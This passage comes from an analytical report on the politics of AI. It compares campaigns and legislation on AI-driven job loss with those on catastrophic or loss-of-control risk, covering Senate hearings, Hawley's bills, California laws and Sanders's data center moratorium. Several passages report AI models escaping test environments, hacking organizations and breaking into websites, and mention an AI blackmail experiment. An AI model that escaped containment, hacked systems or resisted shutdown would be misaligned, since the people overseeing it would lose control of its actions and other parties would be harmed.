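The accusation of priming is weaker. The question whether America is rigged came from a survey in December 2025, while the questions about AI came from separate surveys in January and March. The phrase about technology that further stacks the deck comes from Blue Rose's summary, not from a survey question. ITIF also complains that Blue Rose buried an even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) and led with the 69% who thought AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. But both results are on the same slide,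 along with a question ITIF leaves out, on which 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 39% were pessimistic.

Blue Rose's data give a better reason for caution. In its polling, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job in the next year when the question gave no cause. Anyone worried about losing a job to AI should also be worried about losing a job for any reason. Mentioning AI probably raised some people's answers, so the 56% partly measures dislike of AI.

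The sample script opens with lost jobs and asks for new ones, so its demand fits its complaint and it is not a proxy for concern about catastrophe. If it has an ulterior motive, it is to win elections, which does not make the plan a bad one. ITIF accepts that the underlying anxiety is real, and thinks pollsters should have asked how badly governments help displaced workers find new jobs. Blue Rose does not name a funder for the research.

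The script succeeded while attacking the rich, even though inequality did poorly in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. The script first tells viewers that their own jobs are at risk, so anger at billionaires may work better when people can see what they personally stand to lose.

### The dispute among campaigners

Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, also wants to start with everyday harms. He told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers will bring hundreds of people to a protest, but rich technologists' conversations about extinction will not. He calls these everyday issues "symptoms" of the enormous power of a few billionaire investors and executives, who answer to nobody.

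McCoy combines job loss and catastrophe because he thinks they have the same cause, whereas Sherman uses job loss to introduce the risk of catastrophe. McCoy's diagnosis explains concentrated wealth better than it explains loss of control, since a public laboratory with an elected board could also build a system it couldn't switch off.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would try to address everyone's complaints and end up dropping the issue of extinction. Crowds rally for data center moratoriums or child safety laws, which he thinks aren't necessarily good policy. In his view, the AI safety community's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could ruin both. He admits that insiders are poor at explaining themselves to outsiders and says he has no solution.

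McCoy answers that Congress will pass something on AI regardless, and that organized groups will decide what is in it. If people worried about extinction stay out of politics, their concerns will be left out anyway. Transformer adds that extinction already comes last among the public's concerns, so it may need allies to get on the agenda. But a subject can reach legislators without much public demand. ControlAI, a British campaign group with three full-time staff, persuaded more than 100 members of parliament to publicly back AI safety measures, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

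The post nevertheless sides with McCoy and Sherman. Its author, a technology entrepreneur, argues that many protections against everyday harms, such as testing, incident reports and independent oversight, would also help to control the most advanced AI. If the public won these protections for its own reasons, it could keep them in place. The author calls this "unproven" and the claim most worth testing. The claim is more convincing for chatbots that harm children than for layoffs, since an inspector might check a chatbot for several kinds of dangerous behavior, but unemployment insurance doesn't involve inspecting AI.

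One reader of the post thinks extinction risk is "massively overblown" and would refuse to join a movement devoted to it, but would join one about harms that are already visible. A broader campaign would therefore gain a member, but that member would have no reason to object if legislators offered to protect workers in return for deleting a clause about loss of control. Ana, the translator in the invented case, might also join, and she would leave once her agency restored her rates. Leicht's fear is most realistic if a campaign recruits people through concern about jobs and never persuades them of anything else.

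Other campaigners see no need to bring up job loss first. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die," and finds that they want to hear more. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while an episode it sponsored on the popular channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. Another YouTuber's video about an AI experiment did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and it then reached 10 million views.

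These numbers show that frightening stories can hold people's attention, especially when a popular channel tells them, but not that viewers will act afterward. PauseAI, which campaigns openly on extinction, helped organize a London march that its British branch calls the largest ever devoted exclusively to AI's risks. Around 300 people came. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI accounted for only half of the participation, and the rest came from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with harms that AI already causes.

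Some funders support more than one approach. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 media projects on AI safety, and its application form mentions spending $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for online creators required 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society, and both workplace automation and catastrophe counted toward that share. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mainly discusses AI in relation to jobs. Her videos may prepare viewers to hear about extinction, or may just inform them about work.

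### Choosing a message by survey

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to organizations surveying the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI." He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He points to a large British study in which warnings of extinction largely failed while messages about warfare and the environment worked better, and he expects a flood of messages on those subjects. He compares this to oil companies spreading fear of nuclear power, which he blames for millions of deaths from air pollution. Ng has a policy goal too, as the same letter supports a White House proposal to stop states from passing laws that limit AI development.

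A message can perform well in a survey and also be true. Someone who believes that AI threatens both jobs and lives can honestly begin with the one her audience cares about. Ng's objection is stronger when the opening is untrue, as with the claim about 75% of jobs in Blue Rose's script, or when it hides what the speaker wants. A call center worker who signs a petition after hearing about layoffs could reasonably feel cheated if its only demand turned out to be a kill switch.

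FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* is also based on message testing, but it advises campaigners to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. This would address part of Ng's complaint by giving audiences something to support as well as something to fear, but it would be of little use to Sherman, who needs them to take the fear seriously.

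Ng says he considers both the merits of an argument and whether the group making it holds a consistent position or changes it to whatever might sway the public. Consistency is a reasonable test of the side-roads tactic. A group that opens with layoffs in Ohio and with children's safety in London can pass if it asks for the same safety rules in both places and says why it wants them.

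## Which concern reaches hearings, bills and laws

Campaigners need legislators to act, whether they open with layoffs or with extinction. Legislators have discussed AI a great deal since 2023, but have mostly dealt with the two concerns in separate hearings and bills. By the fall of 2026, Congress had passed none of the main bills on either, while California had passed laws on both.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

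For *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of Kenya, India, Germany and the United States. They chose countries whose official records let them match each speech to its speaker, so the sample is varied but not random.

They first searched the speeches for terms related to AI, automation and algorithms, which produced 19,411 candidates. They then had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro classify whether each one connected the technology to work, such as jobs, wages, skills or surveillance by employers. That left 5,317 speeches. The model also labeled whether the speaker presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and which response the speaker proposed. Its input did not include the speaker's party.

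To check these labels, the lead human coder classified 538 speeches by hand. The model agreed with this coder on whether a speech was about AI and work in 97.8% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.947 out of 1. A second coder classified 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement fell to 85.8% and kappa to 0.679. The model's labels are therefore reliable for ordinary speeches but less so for borderline ones.

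AI and work is a small subject that is growing quickly. Multiplying the share of speeches that mention AI by the share of those that concern work gives:

2023: 1.06% × 18.0% ≈ 0.19% of all speeches

2026: 1.70% × 33.8% ≈ 0.57% of all speeches

Parties raise the subject about equally often but say very different things about it. In speeches that took a clear view, radical-left parties called AI a threat to work about nine times in ten and an opportunity less than a third of the time; a speech could do both. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80% to 86% of such speeches and threat in about a third. Social democrats mentioned the two about equally, and greens leaned toward threat. Parties in government were more optimistic than parties in opposition.

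Other researchers have found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support radical right parties. Surprisingly, these parties' members of parliament talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national competition and the danger of falling behind fit the parties' usual rhetoric better than workplace rules do. A party may not take up the economic concern even when automation threatens its voters' jobs.

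Speakers in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among the most likely to describe a threat, while those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly toward opportunity. Chueri and Törnberg warn against reading much into national rankings, because parliaments keep their records differently.

Even in speeches about work, politicians mostly proposed investing in AI and helping with its adoption, which made up 55.2% of the responses they mentioned. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Compensation, which includes unemployment insurance, redistribution, shorter hours and basic income, made up 2.3%. The regulation figure overstates concern about ordinary jobs, since its largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative industries and the media. Of the talk of threats, 14.8% was about falling behind in the AI economy, which is a reason to adopt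 AI faster.

The study provides almost no evidence about the catastrophe concern, because Chueri and Törnberg selected speeches for their connection to work and had no label for extinction or loss of control. If a member warned of mass unemployment and human extinction in one speech, the data would record only the threat to work. The other 14,094 candidate speeches might include many warnings of catastrophe or hardly any. The search terms appeared in only 1.3% of all speeches, so catastrophe cannot have come up in a larger share than that unless members discussed it without using any of those terms.

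The speeches also come from full sittings, mainly of lower houses. Legislators question experts and executives in committees, where a few witnesses can have much more influence on what legislators hear.

### Who spoke at the Senate's oversight hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six AI oversight hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. They covered journalism, election deepfakes, general rules for AI and the views of industry insiders. Twenty-one people testified over 15 hours, and none represented a union. Leach classes eight of them simply as technology industry, and another five had past or partial ties to it.

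Leach found three recurring themes in the testimony that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it to protect American values. Senators often dropped the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that existing systems could not yet help cure cancer or address climate change, but Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses."

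According to the distraction hypothesis, present harms are neglected because of talk about extinction. Leach attributes the neglect to AI's promised benefits instead. Even Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, told the senators that general AI could be worth $14 quadrillion.

Some witnesses at these hearings did warn of catastrophe. Russell testified alongside Yoshua Bengio, another prominent scientist who warns of it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. But their warnings did not persuade the chairman, Blumenthal, to slow AI down. He thought "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away, but still said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

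Leach was the only coder, she was looking for ideas that serve the industry, and she gives examples rather than counts, so her study can't establish how often senators mentioned extinction or jobs. It is better evidence about who testified. Several witnesses were known for warning of catastrophe, and none came from organized labor.

The first hearing, in May 2023, also contains an unusually clear case of a politician recasting a concern about human survival as one about jobs. Blumenthal quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The senator suggested that Altman may have had in mind "the effect on jobs, which is really my biggest nightmare." Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. When pressed, Altman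 said that his industry might "cause significant harm to the world."

Blumenthal took a warning about extinction as a warning about jobs, apparently because he was worried about jobs. A listener can make a warning look like a proxy when the speaker never intended one, which can mislead anyone who studies these debates. Two years later Blumenthal co-sponsored a bill to test AI systems for loss of control.

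### Separate sessions

In the fall of 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues separated the two subjects more formally when they held nine closed AI Insight Forums for senators. One session was on AI and the workforce, and union leaders attended. Another was on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios," and its speakers included Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each concern got one themed session, so it would be hard to argue that extinction risk took labor's place on this agenda.

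The policy roadmap that the four senators published in May 2024 also treated the subjects separately. Its call for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and development was much more specific than any of its proposals on layoffs or catastrophe. It left most of the lawmaking to committees, which tends to keep the subjects separate because different committees handle labor and technology.

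Hearings in 2026 mostly followed those lines. In February, a House committee debated whether employers who use AI need new rules on transparency and bias, or whether existing law is enough (Bloomberg Law, *Lawmakers Weigh Government’s Role in Lowering AI Risk to Workers*, 2026). In July, Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) described two senators' efforts to find out how AI was affecting jobs. On September 30, Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing about "rogue" AI agents and who should pay for the damage they cause (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

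Rev's *AI Effects on Workforce Hearing* is the transcript of a Senate subcommittee hearing at which no witness spoke for workers. The five witnesses came from a local workforce board, a university research center, the free-market Mercatus Center, the Better Business Bureau and a nonprofit that promotes hiring by skill. Ken Clark of the workforce board said that AI was changing far more jobs than it was replacing, and that the bigger danger was the loss of entry-level jobs in which people gain experience. The labor economist Liya Palagashvili explained why the evidence was so poor, noting that the share of firms reporting AI use jumped from 10% to 17% as soon as the Census Bureau broadened one survey question.

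Some of the witnesses praised the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would have the Department of Labor collect better data. This modest measure is appropriate because experts still disagree about whether AI has had much effect on work.

The two concerns were more likely to come up together when nobody had to write a law. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power." According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Rep. Dave Min's website, Republican Eli Crane asked whether people might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Min, a Democrat, feared "a revolution" once people in his district began to feel AI's effects. Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, did not think AI would kill everyone but still wanted the government to fund safety research.

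In August, after AI models had escaped their test environments and hacked other organizations, 19 House members asked the Speaker for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). Their letter begins with the hacks, which they feared could foreshadow "a much larger catastrophe," and then turns to the millions of workers who might lose their jobs. A single hearing can cover both concerns, but a statute has to assign work to particular departments, and the department that could test a model for deception is unlikely to be the one that counts layoffs.

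### One senator, two bills

Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has sponsored a bill for each concern. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up federal testing of the most powerful AI systems. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would make employers report how AI affects their staff.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | Job Impacts Clarity Act |
|---|---|---|
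| Introduced | September 29, 2025 | November 5, 2025 |
| Sponsors | Hawley and Blumenthal | Hawley and Mark Warner |
| Senate committee | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
| Department in charge | Energy | Labor |
| Who must comply | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publicly traded companies, federal agencies and any private firms that later rules add |
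| Main duty | Join a testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request | Report every quarter on layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining due to AI |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day, and no release of the system without taking part | None |
| Labor effects | One of several kinds of incident to study | The whole subject |
| Loss of control | The main subject | Not mentioned |

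The Risk Evaluation Act defines a loss-of-control scenario broadly. The definition covers a system that resists being shut down or pursues goals its designers didn't intend, but also one that "behaves contrary to its instruction," which could describe an ordinary software fault. The Act would require the Department of Energy to help Congress judge whether AI could threaten humanity's existence, and to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. The department's program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

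The bill does mention work in its definition of an "adverse AI incident," which includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets." Read literally, the "and" might require all three to erode at once. In its plan for permanent oversight, the department would also have to assess threats to competition, including in labor markets.

These clauses would do little for workers. A laboratory test may show that a model can do a bookkeeper's tasks, but not how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs. The bill also offers nothing to anyone laid off. It treats damage to the labor market as something to study, and fines only developers who stay out of the program, withhold information the program requests, or release a system without meeting those duties.

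The Job Impacts Clarity Act is narrower and more practical. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an employer would report how many layoffs and how many hires were "substantially due" to AI. It would also report positions it had decided not to fill, which matters because a firm can shrink without dismissing anyone. The Department of Labor would publish the totals and, twice a year, an analysis of the net effect.

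These texts give no sign that Hawley is using one concern to advance the other. Each bill's main demand fits the danger it addresses, and passing either bill would not affect the case for the other. The testing bill contains no remedy for people who lose their jobs, as it probably would if he wanted loss-of-control testing mainly to protect jobs. The division between the bills is weaker evidence that he sees the dangers as unrelated, because the Senate's committee system would encourage him to separate them anyway.

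### Where the federal bills stand

The Risk Evaluation Act got new attention in September 2026, when employees of AI companies publicly warned of catastrophe. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal urged congressional leaders to allow a vote, citing swarms of AI agents that had broken into public websites. But the Speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should not "smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess that lasted until after the midterm elections. President Trump also opposed urgent regulation. At the end of the month, he announced that technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police," according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

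Other catastrophe bills compete with Hawley's. One from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require AI companies to build in a kill switch. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a data center moratorium, went further with a bill to ban superintelligence. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes the ban as permanent and enforced by a new Cabinet department.

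Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework for "catastrophic" risks. The framework is a sign of how far the subject has moved since her 2017 AI bill, which did not call for any study of loss of control.

Economic bills have also multiplied. In June 2026 the Job Impacts Clarity Act gained a House version, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Both versions were still before Congress in early December, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). In September Senator Mark Kelly proposed a federal trust fund for workers, paid for by the companies that gain most from AI (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). The presidents of the Teamsters and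 the American Federation of Teachers endorse the plan in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of statements that Kelly's office published.

In October Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Kelly and Wyden are proposing compensation, a response that barely appeared in speeches from the 33 parliaments. The speeches end in April 2026, so they may not include the start of a change. Chueri and Törnberg expected that visible job losses could make compensation more prominent.

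So far both sets of bills have advanced, and growth in one has not obviously held back the other. The biggest exception could be a bipartisan Senate draft. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes negotiations over a "duty of care," under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws. A federal law against catastrophe could then cancel the worker protections that states have passed if the override extended to employment, though not if it covered only the safety of advanced models. For workers, the wording of this clause may matter more than how many hearings Congress holds on extinction.

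### California's vetoes and second attempts

California offers a better comparison, because one governor, Gavin Newsom, has ruled on major bills about each concern.

In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued them if they failed to take care and a disaster followed. Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

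Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not they were used for something risky. He said it would impose strict standards on the basic functions of large models while ignoring smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and he feared it would give people a false sense of security.

SAG-AFTRA took its economic and safety demands to the legislature separately. It supported SB 1047, which was not a labor bill, since nothing in it would have protected an actor's income. The union also backed two bills that did address actors' income by limiting the use of digital replicas of performers. Newsom had signed both earlier the same month.

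A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed a lighter bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while several business groups opposed it. Newsom said it would protect the public while letting the industry grow. The bill's only protection for workers covers employees who report dangers at AI companies.

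Two weeks later Newsom vetoed SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act." The bill would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions and barred them from relying solely on such a system to discipline or fire anyone. Unions sponsored it and business groups opposed it. Newsom called its notice requirements "unfocused" because they covered even innocuous tools, and pointed out that the state's privacy agency was already writing rules on the subject.

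The 2026 session undermines the view that concern about catastrophe competes with concern about automated management. A critic could have drawn that conclusion at the end of 2025, when California had enacted a law on the first but not the second. On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed SB 947, which the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes as a successor to SB 7, along with several other bills on AI at work. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and if they rely on one primarily, a person must check the decision against other information. SB 951 requires employers to say when AI is a substantial cause of a mass layoff. The state Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills, citing compliance costs and possible penalties.

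| Bill | Main subject | What it requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Safety plans, shutdown ability, liability | Vetoed 2024 |
| SB 53 | Catastrophe | Published safety plans, incident reports | Signed 2025 |
| SB 7 | Automated management | Notice to workers, human review | Vetoed 2025 |
| SB 947 | Automated management | Human review of discipline and dismissal | Signed 2026 |
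| SB 951 | Job loss | AI's role stated in layoff notices | Signed 2026 |

On each concern, Newsom rejected a first bill as badly targeted and signed another the following year. His decisions look more like a preference for narrow rules than for one concern over the other. The politics may also have changed, since by September 2026 AI was a bigger public issue and the midterm elections were weeks away. The AFL-CIO, the national union federation, said companies had spent millions of dollars trying to defeat the labor bills.

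Separate bills still addressed the dangers, even when Newsom signed them on the same day. His office's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), also covers a law that requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and screen the genetic material they send out, to keep dangerous biological tools out of the wrong hands. The law appears under its own heading, well away from the rules on dismissals.

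Supporters of the two kinds of law use some of the same language. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California labor federation, said the new laws would "ensure human control over this technology." Researchers who worry about loss of control could use the same words, but they would mean that people can stop a system that is working against them. Gonzalez was talking about laws that, among other things, put a person in charge of firing decisions. An employer could comply with SB 947 while running a model that nobody could switch off.

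### What the laws require

Both concerns have produced binding state law, and the economic concern has produced more of it. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, points out that California's AI labor laws are also some of the only ones in the country. The strictest protect particular public jobs. In September, Newsom signed one law that bars California State University from replacing faculty with AI and another that requires public school employees and contractors to be human.

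Private employers have kept much more freedom. SB 947 affects how they dismiss people but does not stop them from replacing staff with AI. The main laws on mass layoffs only require disclosure, and those in California, New York and Connecticut do not give displaced workers an income. Legislators have done even less about the concentration of wealth, which is half of the economic concern. Kelly's trust fund would address it, but it is still a bill.

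Disclosure laws depend on what companies choose to report. According to Giella, New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025, and no employer cited AI in a notice over the next year. Either AI caused none of those layoffs or employers didn't report it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told her that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." New York's legislature has since passed a broader reporting bill. In *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), Senator Michelle Hinchey was still urging the governor to sign it in August.

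Connecticut's disclosure rule took effect in October 2026, and California's will follow in July 2027. SB 53 also relies on companies to report on themselves, but a developer that hides a serious incident risks a fine and exposure by a whistleblower whom the law protects. The federal Job Impacts Clarity Act is closer to New York's checkbox. Employers would decide for themselves which layoffs were "substantially due" to AI, and the bill sets no penalty for leaving some out.

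## Alliances and splits between unions, safety campaigners and populists

Most legislators address jobs and catastrophic AI risk in separate bills, but Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont combined them in one, a proposed federal halt to building AI data centers. Sanders, an independent who twice ran for the Democratic presidential nomination, has discussed AI with union presidents and with scientists who fear extinction, so his record is useful for checking whether a politician switches between these concerns depending on the audience. Unions, safety campaigners and right-wing populists have also started signing the same documents. They agree more on opposing a few very rich technology companies than on what should happen to AI.

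### From "artificial labor" to superintelligence

In October 2025 Sanders's staff on the Senate labor committee warned in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, 2025) that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. To get that number, they took 15,638 tasks from O\*NET, the database Frey and Osborne had used, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how far machines could automate each one. They counted an occupation's core tasks double, converted the occupation's score into a percentage of workers displaced, and multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation. For fast food and counter workers this came to 89%, or 3.3 million jobs.

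The weakest step is converting tasks to workers, because a restaurant that automates most of a cashier's tasks may still need her for the rest. The staff admitted that their analysis "reflects all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT." Four months later, Sanders cited the number in the Senate and called the report "well-researched" without mentioning ChatGPT.

Sanders's staff proposed a labor program: a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a robot tax, laws to more than double union membership, and a requirement that large companies give workers at least 20% of their stock and 45% of their board seats. The report makes no argument about extinction, even when it quotes a claim that would alarm someone worried about loss of control. In a table of companies adopting "artificial labor," it lists Meta's layoffs beside Mark Zuckerberg's statement to investors that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve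 themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight."

That December, Sanders called for a national halt to data center construction, probably the first member of Congress to do so. According to E&E News' *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, he cited AI's effects on employment and children's development.

Extinction became prominent in Sanders's speeches after he visited California in February 2026. Transformer reports that he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Berkeley offices of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president. On February 20 he spoke at Stanford University at an event called "Who Controls the Future of AI: The Oligarchs or The People?" (San José Spotlight, *Bernie Sanders warns about AI tsunami at Stanford town hall*, 2026). Five days later, he told the Senate that superintelligent AI could escape human control and "pose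 an existential threat to the human race" (Sanders, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Sanders told the Senate that he had recently met researchers in California and that Geoffrey Hinton had warned him about AI. He didn't name the researchers, so the speech doesn't establish whether Yudkowsky and Soares influenced him. He spent more of it on jobs and billionaires than on extinction.

### Two audiences in two weeks

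On April 16 Sanders held a press conference with the leaders of several large unions. The lectern read "AI MUST BENEFIT WORKERS," according to the Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers compared AI to the North American Free Trade Agreement, which he blamed for destroying millions of jobs after politicians had promised prosperity and retraining. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* quotes Sanders asking how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan. Sanders also accused the world's richest people of wanting to replace human workers, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. None of these reports quotes anyone on extinction, though reporters may have left out such remarks.

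Thirteen days later Sanders hosted four scientists for a discussion called *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. Max Tegmark and David Krueger joined him in Washington, and Zeng Yi and Xue Lan took part from China. Sanders listed lost jobs, lonely teenagers, surveillance and damage to elections, and said that loss of control could have "an even more frightening impact." He asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he gave AI a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. Tegmark thought the risk was probably much higher than 20% without regulation, and Krueger put it above 50% if nobody acted.

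| Date | Occasion | Jobs | Rich owners of AI | Loss of control | What Sanders or his staff wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Staff report | Main subject | Prominent | Absent | Labor laws, robot tax |
| February 25, 2026 | Senate speech | Prominent | Prominent | Prominent | Halt to new data centers |
| April 16 | Event with unions | Main subject | Prominent | Absent from news reports | Halt to new data centers |
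| April 29 | Panel of scientists | Brief | Brief | Main subject | International cooperation |
| August 10 | Letter to AI executives | Absent | Absent | Main subject | Pause in AI development |
| September 3 | Announcement of a ban | Absent | Prominent | Main subject | Ban on superintelligence, temporary pause |

Sanders is unlikely to have changed his mind between the two April events, so he was probably choosing his subject to suit his audience. This is only weak evidence of a strategic proxy, because he asked the union leaders to support the same halt he had defended in the Senate on both grounds, and he mentioned jobs to the scientists before saying something else frightened him more. Still, a union member who heard only the April 16 speeches might not have realized that extinction was one of his reasons for the halt.

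The later change has a different explanation, the Hugging Face incident in July. In a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Sanders (2026) reminded each company of an earlier promise to stop if its technology became too dangerous, and told them to pause. He didn't mention layoffs in the letter, and jobs are also missing from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the September announcement of a bill with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. He responded to news about loss of control by talking about that risk, as someone would if they cared about it for its own sake.

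Sen. Bernie Sanders's most consistent theme is who owns AI. In a February statement from his office, he objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of the economy, democracy and humanity. He used the same sentence in March and a similar one in September. But ownership does not seem to be his only concern, because his September bill would bar any "person or entity" from building superintelligence, including a laboratory owned by its workers. This weakens the argument a skeptic could make that jobs and extinction are both proxies for his much older dispute with billionaires.

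People on opposite sides of the distraction debate noticed Sanders's new emphasis. The podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) presents the April panel as part of his "descent into doomerism." One of the panelists wrote in *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders* that hearing him speak clearly about human extinction confirmed that he was a politician of principle. Sanders held a labor event two weeks before the panel, so in April he had evidently not given up labor for extinction risk. The August letter and September announcement fit the critics' complaint better.

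### What would end the moratorium

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez published the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026). It would stop companies from building or upgrading any site that develops or runs AI at scale, or any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has very dense or liquid-cooled equipment.

Sanders's bill opens with ten warnings from executives and scientists. Six predict lost jobs, and only Hinton's estimate is plainly about extinction. A second list contains calls for regulation or a pause, including the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Sanders therefore used mostly forecasts about work as evidence of harm, but his precedents for a halt came mostly from people worried about safety.

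Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that met three sets of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium:

1. The federal government reviews AI products before release, so that they do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity."
2. Workers share in the economic gains, and policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing them.
3. New data centers create union jobs, do no environmental harm, do not raise electricity bills, receive no subsidies, and go ahead only if the affected community agrees.

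The bill ties the two dangers together much more strictly than a petition that mentions both in one sentence. Neither a generous settlement on jobs nor proof that engineers could control AI would end the halt on its own. To discourage a race abroad, the bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

The moratorium is an indirect remedy, though. Employers and researchers could keep using existing data centers, and the moratorium would slow them only by limiting how much computing power companies could add.

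According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), more than 100 communities had already passed local moratoriums and 12 states were considering their own. But Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) reports that most members of Congress in both parties had rejected the idea.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

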